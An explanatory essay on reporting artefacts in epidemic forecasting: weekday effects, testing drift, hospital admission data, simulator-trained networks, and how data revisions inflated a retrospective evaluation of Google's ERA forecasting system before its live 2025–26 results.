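A fixed factor assumes that office routines stay the same. If a health department hires weekend staff and its Sunday factor rises from 0.7 to 0.9, a steady 100 cases a day produces a Sunday report of 90. Dividing by the old factor gives an estimate of 129, and this error continues until there are enough new Sundays to re-estimate the factor.

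### The weekday in Google's model

Google's 2020 model had no weekday input. Arık and colleagues listed its failure to predict sudden changes in trend as a limitation, and hoped that "more optimal temporal encoding" and additional covariates would help. The 2021 version added the day of the week to account for "the cadence of data updates". The weekday input addresses a different problem, since a weekly cycle repeats and a sudden change in reporting may happen only once.

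In the American version, the weekday affects the rates of contact, diagnosis and hospitalization. Like a location bias, this input makes the model represent a reporting pattern as a change in what happens to patients, most directly through the diagnosis rate.

Suppose that in one state an average of 2% of undocumented infected people are diagnosed each day and 8% recover. To reproduce the weekly pattern above, the model's diagnosis rate must be 2.2% from Monday to Friday and 1.4% on Sunday. If each undocumented person infects 0.12 others a day and diagnosed people infect nobody, the model's formula gives a reproduction number of 1.18 on weekdays and 1.28 on Sundays. Some of this change could be real, because people whose test site is closed on Sunday wait longer for a diagnosis, but none of it is real if the laboratory just uploads Sunday's results on Monday.

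The weekday effect mostly cancels out over a week, so it should have little effect on forecasts several weeks ahead. It could mislead someone reading daily estimates of the reproduction number. Arık and colleagues plot a 28-day average of that number, which would hide the weekly swings.

The contact rate is poorly suited to representing the reporting cycle because a change in contacts affects confirmed cases only after people have passed through the exposed and undocumented compartments, which smooths out short fluctuations. If people spend an average of five days in the exposed compartment, the shortest the model allows, and ten in the undocumented compartment, a 30% weekly swing in infections becomes a swing of about 1% in diagnoses. The American model also has a mobility index, which can represent real differences in movement between weekdays and weekends. The weekday is not among the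 ten most important time-varying inputs to the contact rate of undocumented people.

In the American version, death rates depend only on fixed characteristics of each place, such as income and age, so the model has no direct way to reproduce a weekly dip in reported deaths. The Japanese version can directly reproduce this dip because the weekday affects death rates, as well as diagnosis, recovery and hospitalization, though not contact rates.

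It is hard to tell from the published tests whether the weekday input helped. A 28-day forecast period contains four of each weekday, so a stable weekly pattern has almost no effect on the total. When the model learned its rates from all the static and time-varying inputs instead of using constant rates, the percentage error improved by 1.6% for deaths and 2.2% for cases. The uncertainties were 2.9% and 3.7%, so even the combined effect of all these inputs may have been zero.

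### One number for seven days

How Google's model encodes the weekday also limits what it can learn. Arık and colleagues convert categories to integers and rescale every input to between 0 and 1. If the numbering starts on Monday, Monday is 0, Tuesday is 1/6 and Sunday is 1. The model multiplies this number by a weight and adds it to the other terms that determine a rate.

A single weight can therefore produce only a steady rise or fall from the first day of the week to the last, then a jump back. The table shows the best straight-line fit to the earlier pattern for two ways of numbering the days.

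| Day | Reported | Fit with Monday as 0 | Fit with Sunday as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 110 | 119 | 98 |
| Tuesday | 110 | 113 | 99 |
| Wednesday | 110 | 106 | 100 |
| Thursday | 110 | 100 | 101 |
| Friday | 110 | 94 | 102 |
| Saturday | 80 | 87 | 103 |
| Sunday | 70 | 81 | 97 |

With Monday as 0, the line accounts for 64% of the variation between weekdays, about as much as a sine and cosine pair. With Sunday as 0, it accounts for only 2%, because the two low days, Saturday and Sunday, are at opposite ends of the scale. The sigmoid function in Google's model bends the line slightly but can't produce a dip in the middle.

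Lagged copies can remove this limitation. The formula for each rate includes the values of time-varying inputs from the previous k days, each with its own weight. If the weekday number is scaled from 0 on Monday to 1 on Sunday, yesterday's number minus the number from the day before is 1/6 on most days. On Tuesdays it is −1, because yesterday was Monday (0) and the day before was Sunday (1). Opposite weights on these two copies pick out Tuesday. With six lags and the constant bias, the model can fit any weekly pattern, whichever day is 0. Six indicator variables would do the same more simply, with weights that are much easier to interpret.

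A weekday weight shared by all places would average different effects, as with change indicators, so it would be wrong both for Riverside County, which published nothing at weekends, and for places that published every day. Each place would need its own weekday effects, perhaps with a penalty that pulls them towards a common pattern where data are scarce.

### Two tests of weekday inputs

Altieri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried adding a weekday input to two of their models of cumulative county deaths. The input was 1 on Sundays and Mondays and 0 on other days. They measured forecast errors from 22 March to 20 June 2020 at a three-day horizon, which is short enough for the weekday to matter.

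The first model fits a separate straight line to each county's latest four days. That window is too short to estimate the indicator's effect, because a forecast made on a Saturday uses data from Tuesday to Friday, when the indicator is always 0. The researchers therefore extended the window to seven days, which raised the mean absolute error from 7.0 to 7.2 deaths before they added the indicator. Adding it raised the error to 7.4.

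Even so, the indicator reduced the error on most days of the week, but a large error in forecasts made on Tuesdays outweighed these gains. Altieri and colleagues do not explain the Tuesday error, but the training window may explain it. On a Tuesday, the window ends with Sunday and Monday, the two days the indicator marks, so the model can mistake a recent change in the epidemic for a weekday effect.

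For example, a county's cumulative deaths might rise by 10 a day from 100 on Tuesday to 140 on Saturday, then reach 160 on Sunday and 180 on Monday. If deaths continue at 20 a day, Thursday's total will be 240. A straight line fitted to all seven days predicts 211. Adding the indicator lowers the forecast to 193, because the model attributes most of the faster rise to the weekend.

The second model pools data from all counties, so it has far more Sundays and Mondays to learn from. Adding the indicator still raised its error from 11.5 to 11.7. These differences are small, and the indicator was crude because it gave Sunday and Monday the same effect and assumed that cumulative deaths were back to normal by Tuesday. The results are evidence against using this indicator in these models, but only weak evidence against weekday effects in general.

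Weekdays also seemed unimportant in a model that estimates how many Ohio cases are still missing from recent counts. In *A Machine Learning Model for Nowcasting Epidemic Incidence*, Sahai, Gurukar and colleagues (2021) used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the share of cases not yet reported for each date on which people fell ill. The model's inputs are the number of days since that date, the square and cube of that number, the cases reported so far, and the weekday on which the data are read.

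The three inputs based on elapsed time account for 97% of the total importance, a measure of how much each input improves the trees' predictions. The researchers encode the weekday as seven separate indicators, which divides its importance among them. Each indicator scores between 0.1% and 0.3%, lower than any other input, but together they score 1.4%, slightly more than the count of cases reported so far (1.3%).

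The measure also pools all delays. Nearly every case is missing on the first day and hardly any after several weeks, so elapsed time is bound to dominate. Someone correcting yesterday's count already knows how much time has passed and may care much more about the weekday. Sahai and colleagues found that their estimates were less certain on Sundays and Mondays, probably because test processing slows at weekends.

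In the random forest, the weekday changes only the share of cases that have been reported, whereas in a Bayesian model of the same Ohio data it changes the expected number of people who fall ill, with a separate effect for each county. The random forest came closer to the final counts in the paper's comparison, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for this to show which placement of the weekday effect is better.

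### When ascertainment drifts

A weekly pattern is easy to separate from the epidemic because it repeats, and because the varying delay between infection and report smooths out short fluctuations in infections. Changes in testing are harder to separate because they don't repeat regularly and can last long enough to resemble changes in infections. If testing changes on a known date, a modeller can include an indicator for the change. If it expands or declines gradually, the model should let ascertainment vary over time.

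One option is a random walk, in which each week's ascertainment equals the previous week's plus a small random change on a logarithmic scale:

log a(t) = log a(t − 1) + ε(t)

If the standard deviation of ε is 0.1, the typical change is about 10% a week. After ten weeks, the standard deviation of the cumulative change is 0.32, so ascertainment that began at 20% could easily be 15% or 27%. A random walk can follow a slow rise in home testing without the modeler having to specify when the rise began.

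But transmission also changes gradually. Ignoring reporting delays, the growth factor of reported cases is the growth factor of infections multiplied by that of ascertainment. The table gives three explanations for a 10% weekly rise in reported cases, assuming that each infection leads to the next after exactly five days.

| Weekly change in infections | Weekly change in ascertainment | Weekly change in reports | Reproduction number |
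|---|---|---|---|
| +10% | None | +10% | 1.07 |
| None | +10% | +10% | 1.00 |
| +21% | −9% | +10% | 1.15 |

All three fit the case counts equally well and give the same forecast of next week's reports, so neither the training loss nor a short-term forecast score can distinguish them. They would lead to different decisions, because infections are rising in two of them and steady in the third.

If a model lets both transmission and ascertainment drift over time, its estimates depend on how much the modeller allows each to vary. If transmission can change quickly and ascertainment only slowly, the model will attribute most changes in reports to transmission. That assumption may be reasonable while testing is stable, but it would be a poor one when a government starts handing out free tests.

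More weeks of data eventually rule out some explanations. Ascertainment that starts at 20% and grows by 10% a week would pass 100% in 17 weeks, and a large epidemic slows as it runs out of susceptible people. Forecasters usually need an answer sooner, so they have to take ascertainment from other data, as Goldwasser does. The confidence intervals then don't account for errors in that source, so they are too narrow if the source is uncertain.

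### Separating the epidemic from its observation

The weekday input and drifting ascertainment raise the same design question, which is whether a change belongs to the epidemic or to its measurement. Memon and colleagues argue that models should keep the two apart, especially if governments use them to choose policies. They propose building epidemic models as world models, which represent how a hidden state changes in response to actions and how that state produces the available data. In slightly simplified notation, the two parts are:

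x(t + 1) ~ P(x(t), u(t))

o(t) ~ Ω(x(t), u(t − 1))

The hidden state x includes infections, immunity and behavior, and u is the government's action, such as a lockdown. P gives the probabilities of the next state, and Ω gives the probabilities of the observed data o. The action appears in both equations because a policy can change testing and reporting as well as the epidemic.

For instance, a lockdown might reduce infections from 1,000 to 800 a day and also close some test sites, which lowers the share of infections that are reported from 20% to 15%. Reported cases then fall from 200 to 120 a day. A model that assumes lockdowns affect only transmission will attribute the whole 40% fall to fewer infections, although infections fell by only 20%.

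Google's model is open to this error because its policy inputs affect only the contact rates. Arık and colleagues simulated policies with the model and found that closing schools was associated with the largest fall in predicted infections. They stress that such results are highly uncertain. If school closures also changed who got tested, the estimate would include the effect on testing.

Even if a model separates the two parts, the data may be insufficient to estimate each one. Memon and colleagues acknowledge that infections, behavior and reporting are hard to tell apart when observations are noisy and delayed. They suggest combining several kinds of data and adding knowledge of how diseases spread. The added data can have reporting faults too. In a Kenyan study they cite, 12% of people said they did not wear masks, while direct observation found that nearly 90% did not comply.

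The argument for the separation is sound, but their own experiments do not test whether it improves estimates of infections. In one, they convert infections to hospitalizations with a fixed ratio, which rules out drift. In another, their language model predicts hospitalization trends, so its results cannot be compared with a known number of infections.

### Changes with no precedent

Every encoding relies on past examples. If a health department announces that it will adopt a wider case definition next Monday, a modeller can add a change indicator, but the indicator is 0 on every day of the training data. Its weight therefore has no effect on the loss, and training cannot estimate it. Altieri and colleagues had the same problem with their Saturday forecasts. They could solve it with a longer window, but that doesn't help here because the change has not happened yet. The modeller has to supply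 the size of the effect, perhaps using data from another state that has already adopted the definition.

The training data for Google's American model began on 22 January 2020, so in November 2020 the model had no earlier Thanksgiving or Christmas to learn from. A weekday input would treat Thanksgiving as an ordinary Thursday, even if most offices were closed. Daily retraining could add the Thanksgiving counts in time for Christmas, but one example is not enough to separate a holiday effect from other changes that week.

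Using the calendar date itself as an input does not help. Future dates all fall after the training data, so the model has to extrapolate. A linear term continues the latest trend indefinitely, while a decision tree treats all future dates like the last ones it was trained on. An annual sine curve fitted to ten months of data could describe the seasons or just one wave of infections.

A model that cannot predict a break in the data can still widen its prediction intervals after one. Altieri and colleagues base their intervals on the largest relative error of the past five days. For seven-day forecasts in counties with at least 10 deaths, the intervals contained the reported total 88% of the time on average. Counties with poor coverage usually had a sharp jump in recorded deaths, which the researchers suggest may have come from recording errors or backlogs. The intervals widen only after such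 a jump has produced a large error, so they are too narrow for the forecasts made just before it.

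## Hospital admissions and simulated epidemics as other training signals

The daily series of cases and deaths that trained Google's model ended in March 2023, when Johns Hopkins stopped collecting data. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub stopped accepting case forecasts in the week of 20 February and death forecasts in the week of 6 March. According to CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts*, the agency stopped its weekly releases of death forecasts on 9 March.

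The federal public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023, and some of CDC's authority to collect data expired with it. Axios' *CDC changes COVID data reporting as public health emergency ends* reports that CDC stopped posting daily totals of new cases, that states no longer had to report them, and that hospitalizations became the only COVID-19 data available by county. Nirav Shah, CDC's principal deputy director, said the agency could still tell that the virus was spreading, although it no longer counted every case.

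Hospitals had to keep reporting admissions until 30 April 2024. The next day, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub stopped accepting forecasts altogether. Modellers can still train on case and death counts from 2020 to 2023, but they also need current counts to start a forecast, and CDC no longer publishes daily cases.

### What the hubs forecast in 2026

CDC's own forecasting center now coordinates a new COVID-19 Forecast Hub, alongside the older FluSight project for influenza and a hub for RSV. CDC's *Behind the Model*, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions*, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Emergency Department Visit Percentages* and the documentation of the RSV Forecast Hub describe these targets:

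| Disease | Main target | Second target |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | New hospital admissions per week | Percentage of emergency department visits, since June 2025 |
| Influenza | New hospital admissions per week | Percentage of emergency department visits |
| RSV | New hospital admissions per week | Percentage of emergency department visits (optional) |

Most teams focus on hospital admissions. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026), updated on 16 October, combined 13 forecasts of admissions and only four of emergency visits. The ensemble predicted about 3,600 admissions nationwide for the week ending 24 October, with a 95% interval of 2,500 to 5,800.

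The second target is less sensitive to missing hospitals because it is a percentage. Suppose 100 hospitals each have 1,000 emergency visits a week, including five for COVID-19. If 20 typical hospitals stop reporting, the count of COVID-19 visits falls from 500 to 400, but the percentage stays at 0.5%. However, the percentage can also change when visits for other causes do. If all the hospitals report but fewer visits for other causes reduce the total from 100,000 to 80,000, the percentage rises to 0.625% even though the number of COVID-19 visits is the same. CDC notes that admissions tend to lag the percentage by one to two weeks.

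### Why admissions replaced cases and deaths

CDC says it chose admissions because hospitals have reported them widely, because they are common enough to forecast while deaths are not, and because hospitals can respond to a predicted surge by adding staff or delaying elective surgery. Hospitals reported about 3,800 COVID-19 admissions in the week ending 10 October 2026. Divided evenly among 50 states, that is 76 each, and Poisson variation alone would give each state's count a standard deviation of 11% of the mean. If there were a tenth as many deaths, the standard deviation for deaths would be 36% of the mean.

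Admissions also depend less than case counts do on whether people with mild symptoms get tested. Home testing can keep mild infections out of the case count, but hospitals usually do their own tests on patients with severe respiratory symptoms.

Hospital admissions can be hard to predict despite these advantages. FluSight teams began forecasting confirmed influenza admissions in the 2021–22 season. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found that six of 23 models beat a simple baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second.

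### Hospitals that do not report

The federal reporting system typically covered more than 95% of American hospitals each day in the first three years of the pandemic, according to *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* (Reich, Wang and colleagues, 2023). That coverage relied on a legal mandate. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which can exclude hospitals from the federal insurance programs, had required reports since September 2020. The mandate then lapsed, and reporting was voluntary for six months until a new requirement began on 1 November 2024, as set out in CMS's *Updates to the Condition of Participation (CoP) Requirements for Hospitals* (2024). CDC leaves those six months out of its chart.

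A model trained across such a gap could learn a false trend. Suppose a state has 100 hospitals with five admissions each, and 40 of them stop reporting when the mandate ends. The published count falls from 500 to 300, then rises by 67% when the mandate returns, although the epidemic has not changed. Masking the gap avoids this error but removes six months of training data. Dividing by the share of hospitals that report gives the right answer, 300 / 0.6 = 500, only if the missing hospitals average as many admissions as the reporting ones. If the missing hospitals are small and have two admissions each, the true total is 380 and the corrected count is 32% too high.

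The new mandate has not restored the earlier coverage. In the latest week of CDC's October 2026 update, fewer than 80% of hospitals reported complete data in 31 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the country as a whole. Coverage is also incomplete during influenza season, when hospitals most need forecasts. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists 26 states below the same threshold. Some hospitals may only have reported late, and the share of hospitals reporting can differ from the share of patients covered.

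Slow enforcement may contribute. CMS reviews reports in 28-day periods and sends up to four warning letters, the last of which gives the hospital another 30 days. A hospital can therefore go about 142 days without complete reporting before it risks losing its Medicare agreement.

The rules also now let hospitals report one weekly total of new admissions, and bed occupancy for a single day each week, instead of daily figures. A model like Google's, which has a compartment for people currently in hospital, would get one occupancy label a week instead of seven from hospitals that report this way.

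### Who gets admitted

Even a complete count of admissions can misrepresent the trend in infections, because the share of patients doctors admit can change. If 1,000 people with COVID-19 come to a group of hospitals and doctors admit 20% of them, there are 200 admissions. If the number of patients then rises to 1,500 but a shortage of beds forces doctors to admit only the sickest 12%, admissions fall to 180. A model with a constant admission rate will show the epidemic shrinking.

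Confirmed admissions also include people who come to hospital for another reason and test positive. Suppose a group of hospitals admits 2,000 people a week for other reasons and tests them all. If 1% are infected, they add 20 admissions to the weekly count, and if 4% are infected, they add 80. These incidental infections are useful evidence of how widespread the virus is, but they are a poor guide to how many beds COVID-19 will fill. If the hospitals stop testing patients without symptoms, most incidental infections disappear from the count within a week, which looks like a decline in severe disease.

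Recent admission counts are provisional too, and hospitals revise them in both directions.

### Do cases help to forecast admissions?

People usually catch the virus and take a test before they become ill enough for hospital, so case counts should give early warning of admissions. Reich and colleagues tested this idea in California and Massachusetts, which published cases by two different dates. One series uses the date a case was reported, as the Johns Hopkins data did. The other, which the researchers call test-date cases, uses the date of the test in Massachusetts and the earliest known date for the patient in California, such as symptom onset.

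Their models predict each day's admissions from a weighted sum of earlier values. In simplified form:

h(t) = Σₗ [aₗ × h(t − l) + bₗ × c(t − l)] + noise

Here h(t) and c(t) are the fourth roots of admissions and cases on day t, and l is the number of days back. Taking fourth roots makes the variation in large and small waves comparable. One version uses only past admissions, so every b is zero, and the others add one of the case series. For each version, the researchers tried 56 combinations of lags and other settings, chose the combination that performed best on forecasts from December 2020 to June 2021, and tested that combination on forecasts from June 2021 to May 2022.

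Cases gave less warning of hospital admissions than one might expect. Cases counted by test date correlated most strongly with admissions three days later in Massachusetts and four days later in California, while cases counted by report date did not lead admissions. The timing also changed over time in California, where admissions appeared to rise before cases in October 2021 but several weeks after them in spring 2022.

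Two examples show how case counts could both help and harm forecasts of hospital admissions. The table gives the median forecast of daily admissions four weeks ahead, made for California as the Delta wave began and for Massachusetts just before the Omicron peak.

| Model inputs | California, issued 12 July 2021 | Massachusetts, issued 3 January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions only | 458 | 441 |
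| Admissions and report-date cases | 319 | 433 |
| Admissions and test-date cases | 699 | 1,559 |
| Reported admissions four weeks later | 976 | 198 |

Cases counted by test date showed the growth in California sooner, so the model that used them came closest. In Massachusetts, the same sensitivity made it extend the steep rise past the peak. It predicted 83,520 cases a day by the end of January, but the actual average was 4,726, and this error carried over into its forecast of admissions.

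Over the whole test period, the model with report-date cases was about as accurate as the one with admissions alone, and the model with test-date cases was slightly less accurate. In Massachusetts, the test-date model beat the others in 13 of 15 consecutive weeks around the Omicron wave, but its errors in the other two weeks were large enough to outweigh those gains. A user who cares most about ordinary weeks might still prefer the test-date model, but one who needs to know when a wave will peak probably would not.

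Reich and colleagues used final data, which favors case counts because in real time, counts by test date tended to be incomplete for the last three days in Massachusetts and the last seven in California. Massachusetts began publishing zeros on weekends and holidays in July 2021, and California did so in April 2022. These changes made models that had done well earlier perform much worse, so the researchers smoothed the zeros and selected the models again after seeing test results. The study covers two states and one family of linear models, and other models might make better use of cases.

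Cases may help more with deaths, because they precede deaths by weeks instead of days. Admissions come between cases and deaths, but Google's results give little evidence that they improve death forecasts. When Arık and colleagues tested the parts of their later model separately, the hospital compartments improved death forecasts by 1.0%, with an uncertainty of 1.1%, so the gain may have been zero. Their training loss weighted hospitalizations a tenth as heavily as deaths, and some places published no hospital data, so the test does not rule out a larger benefit from complete hospital counts.

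Laboratories measure viral genetic material in wastewater, and this signal does not depend on who seeks a test. Some teams in the current COVID-19 hub use it as an extra input. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) cites research that used it to predict weekly admissions up to four weeks ahead, and an Idaho study that found lead times of up to 11 days. As with cases, a lead does not prove that the signal improves on forecasts made from past admissions alone.

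### Training on simulated epidemics

Cases, deaths, admissions and wastewater all leave the number of infections unknown, but a computer that simulates an epidemic records every infection. In the earlier example of an epidemic that doubled daily, a published count of 191 corresponded to 8,000 new infections. Real data would contain only the 191, but with a simulation, a neural network can receive the 191 as input and use the 8,000 as its training target.

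*OutbreakFlow* applied this idea to COVID-19 in Germany. A network learned to infer a mathematical model's parameters from epidemics the model had generated, and the researchers then applied the network to the real German data. *Simulation as Supervision* (Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues, 2025) trains networks on simulations with many different model structures and reporting faults, so that the networks do not depend on a single set of equations.

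The same group later published its simulator and 500,000 simulated outbreaks. Dudley, Magdaleno and Eisenberg (2026), in *Reservoir*, describe how it generates each one:

1. It draws a disease and a population at random. The disease may spread between people, through insects or through the environment, and the default population ranges from 5,000 to 40 million.
2. It runs a compartmental model in which infections and recoveries happen by chance. Most runs include seasons, and a quarter include interventions such as isolation.
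3. It turns the true infections into reported cases by adding random noise and up to four kinds of reporting fault.
4. It saves both series, along with the true reproduction number for each day.

Each fault is present in some simulations and absent in others. The table compares them with faults in real counts.

| Fault | In the simulator | In real counts |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reporting | The reported share improves during the outbreak | The share can also fall, as it did with home tests |
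| Weekly cycle | A random factor for each day, lower at weekends | Some places publish nothing at weekends or switch to weekly reports |
| Laboratory problems | Accuracy varies between batches of about 100 cases, and overloaded laboratories miss some | Laboratories may publish the delayed cases later as a backlog |
| Reporting delay | The longest delay shrinks during the outbreak | Delays can lengthen when the health system is overburdened |

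The laboratory fault lowers the count on busy days. At a load of 1.8 times the 90th percentile, the formula multiplies the count by exp(−0.2 × (1.8 − 0.8)), or 0.82, so the count omits 18% of the cases. As in real epidemics, the simulated counts can therefore fall furthest short when infections are highest.

The simulator produces no backlogs, new case definitions or successive data vintages. Admissions come only from people ill with the simulated disease, so none are incidental. The only reporting faults are under-reporting and low weekend counts. Dudley and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator ignores limits on hospital beds. Training on these admissions therefore gives a network no examples of a lapse in a reporting mandate or a bed shortage that changes whom doctors admit.

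### When simulated faults differ from real ones

A real case count is still ambiguous even if the model was trained on simulations where the true number of infections is known. Suppose that half of the simulated outbreaks with 100 reported cases have 10% ascertainment, and so 1,000 infections, while the other half have 20% ascertainment and 500 infections. If nothing else in the data distinguishes them, a network trained on squared error will predict the average, 750. It would make the same prediction for a real county with 100 reported cases and 5% ascertainment, where the true number is 2,000.

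In *Learning From Simulators*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2025) prove that such networks converge to the best possible prediction for the mix of epidemics in the simulator, which is 750 in this example. They also derive limits on the error when the simulator is wrong. To judge how wrong it is, modellers can check only some of its features against published counts. Weekend dips are easy to compare, but ascertainment is hard to check without antibody surveys or other outside data.

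Whether the reported share of infections rises or falls in the simulations also matters. In the earlier example of home testing, reported cases halved while infections held steady. In simulations where the reported share never falls, reported cases halve only if infections at least halve. A network trained only on those simulations would probably estimate that infections had fallen sharply in the home testing example.

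The results on real data are nevertheless promising. Dudley and colleagues report that their networks nearly tripled COVID-19 forecasting skill compared with CDC baselines. If skill means the percentage by which a model reduces a simple forecast's error, a rise from 10% to 30%, for example, would lower the error from 90% of the simple forecast's error to 70%. In tests on dengue, which mosquitoes spread, their networks also beat models with built-in physical constraints when both wrongly assumed direct spread between people. This suggests that the method tolerates errors in how a simulator models transmission, but the dengue tests did not examine errors in how a simulator models reporting.

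Dudley and colleagues also describe Mantis, a forecasting model trained entirely on Reservoir's data. They say it was highly accurate for 16 real diseases without further fitting, and public health agencies in several countries use it. Because these forecasts are checked against reported counts, they can be accurate even if the simulated ascertainment is wrong, but the networks' estimates of infections need separate evidence.

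Some modellers train on both simulated epidemics and historical disease records, as in *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025). A model can learn from the records about backlogs and other faults that a simulator leaves out, but the records don't include the true number of infections.

Researchers can also use a simulator to measure how much each fault harms a network's estimates. Reservoir's users can set how often each fault occurs, so they could train one network on outbreaks with long reporting delays and another on the same outbreaks without them. They could then compare both networks' estimates with the true infections. To measure the effect of backlogs this way, researchers would first have to add them to the simulator.

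## Testing models against counts that are later revised

Forecasters can compare a model's estimates with the true number of infections only in simulated outbreaks. In a real epidemic, they have to use published counts, which health authorities may keep revising for weeks. Anyone testing a forecasting model therefore has to choose which version of the data, or vintage, to give the model as inputs and training labels, and which to use for scoring its forecasts.

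| Data the model receives | Counts used for scoring | Question the test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Version available on the forecast date | First published counts | How well would the model have predicted the next published figures? |
| Version available on the forecast date | Final counts | How well would it have predicted the epidemic as later recorded, using only what forecasters knew? |
| Final version | Final counts | How well could it forecast if complete data arrived immediately? |
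| Final version | First published counts | None of practical use |

Hospital planners mostly need an answer to the second question. Researchers who test a model after the season often answer the third instead, because it takes only one download. Arık and colleagues, for example, repeated June 2020 forecasts with October data. The third question is reasonable, but its answer can't be compared with the scores of forecasts that other teams made live.

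In the reporting triangle used earlier, a model that extends the latest weekly change forecasts 44 deaths for week 4 from the counts available at the time and 111 from the final counts. If the final count for week 4 is 110, the first forecast misses by 66 deaths and the second by 1. Researchers call using the final counts in such a test information leakage, because those counts include information from after the forecast date.

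Economists have the same problem, since governments also revise economic statistics. *Forecasting through the Rear-View Mirror* (2014) found that a sizable share of economic data's apparent power to predict Treasury bond returns came from revisions. Investors could not have used that part of the signal, because the revised figures did not exist yet.

### An AI system that writes forecasting models

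The most prominent recent case in epidemic forecasting comes from Google. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A large language model writes a program, ERA runs and scores it, and the language model then rewrites it to improve the score. ERA keeps every version in a tree and usually builds on programs with good scores, but it also returns to ones it has rarely tried to improve.

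One of the paper's six case studies covers COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season. ERA forecast weekly admissions in 52 US states and territories for the current week and the next three, in the format of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. For each forecasting period, it searched through 2,000 programs and made its forecasts with one selected by its WIS over the preceding six weeks. These forecasts had a mean WIS of 25.9, an 11% improvement on the 29.1 of the ensemble that CDC publishes from the hub's forecasts.

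ERA received data for the whole season as they stood on 1 May 2025, although the paper describes the task as forecasting from "lagged and noisy real-time data". In the methods section, Aygün and colleagues acknowledge "ignoring potential differences in data available at the date of forecast". The teams behind the CDC ensemble forecast live, from counts that hospitals later corrected. The comparison is therefore between a model from the third row of the table and forecasts from the second.

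Later revisions could help ERA in two ways. Its latest inputs had already been corrected, and it also selected its programs on revised data. A program that follows the latest count closely will score well when that count is reliable. In a live season, the same program would follow reporting errors just as closely, and a more cautious program might do better.

Another risk of searching through thousands of programs is that repeated search against one validation period can favor programs that happen to suit it, as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns. This effect is unlikely to explain the 11%, because ERA's reported scores come from the weeks after each validation period, where such programs would tend to do worse.

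### Where the 11% came from

In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Johannes Bracher and Sebastian Funk re-analyzed the forecasts, which Aygün and colleagues had shared with them. They grouped the forecasts by how much the latest count available on the forecast date was later revised. For each group, they divided ERA's mean WIS by the CDC ensemble's, so a value below 1 means ERA did better.

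| Later change in the latest count | Share of state-weeks | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

ERA and the ensemble were equally accurate where revisions barely changed the latest count, but ERA's score was 31% better where they changed it by more than a quarter. Grouping the forecasts by the number of admissions added or removed gave a similar result, with a relative WIS of 1.01 for changes of at most one admission and 0.81 for changes of more than 25.

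The nine state-weeks with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, account for 20% of the total difference in WIS between ERA and the ensemble. In those nine, ERA had a mean WIS of 88 and the ensemble 189. Without them, ERA's improvement over the ensemble would fall from 11% to about 9%. One forecast date, 28 December 2024, accounts for 28% of the total difference, and reports from the holiday season are especially prone to revision.

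Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the entire improvement. Their evidence for a large effect is strong, but the table leaves some doubt that leakage explains nearly all of it. ERA still did 8% better where the latest count changed by only 1–5%, and 6% better across all the state-weeks with changes of up to 5%. This remaining advantage could also come from leakage, because the table covers only revisions to the latest count and hospitals may have revised earlier ones too, but some of it could be real skill. Holiday weeks may be hard to forecast for reasons other than revisions, which would make the last group difficult to interpret.

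Rerunning ERA on the data that were available each week would settle the question. Bracher and Funk did not do this because they worked with the existing forecasts. Until someone does, the 2024–25 results are compatible with ERA having no advantage over the ensemble or an advantage of a few percent. Bracher and Funk acknowledge that matching the ensemble would still be a good result.

Aygün and colleagues had argued in their supplement that the improvement reflected better predictions "rather than statistical artifacts". Bracher and Funk offer to link to any reply to their critique, but the version of 6 August 2026 links to none.

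The Nature paper also claims that ERA generated 14 models that beat the CDC ensemble. That comparison uses forecasts for only three dates in April 2025 and the same revised data. Bracher and Funk did not re-examine it.

### The live test of 2025–26

According to Google Research (2026), Google began submitting weekly forecasts from a revised system to the influenza hub in November 2025 and to the COVID-19 and RSV hubs late that year. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) lists the Google model among the forecasts CDC received. Google had to submit its forecasts before the counts were revised, so the revisions could not have leaked into them.

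Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that the system's forecasts consistently matched or outperformed the hub ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) show in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that it had the best average accuracy over the season for all three diseases. Bracher and Funk, who were not part of the project, also report that it ranked first on the leaderboards for all three.

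This success does not contradict their critique, which concerns how Aygün and colleagues measured accuracy in 2024–25. A system can be excellent even if an earlier test exaggerated its advantage. The system had also changed substantially, from selecting one program for each period to combining the forecasts of many generated models. Bracher and Funk add that a model's accuracy relative to its competitors can vary markedly over time, so a lead in one winter does not establish a lead in the previous one.

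The live results are limited to a single season, and the three diseases shared that winter and the same hospital reporting system. Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19, is a consultant on the Google project and a co-author of the paper by Martinson and colleagues. RSV had no public leaderboard in April 2026, so Google relied on its own analysis for that disease. However, the hubs publish the forecasts, so other researchers can recompute the scores.

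The lead is also hard to compare with the previous year's 11%, because the rankings Google Research published in April use the WIS calculated on the logarithms of counts. The 2024–25 scores used ordinary counts, so they depended mostly on places with many admissions, while a logarithmic score gives small states much more influence.

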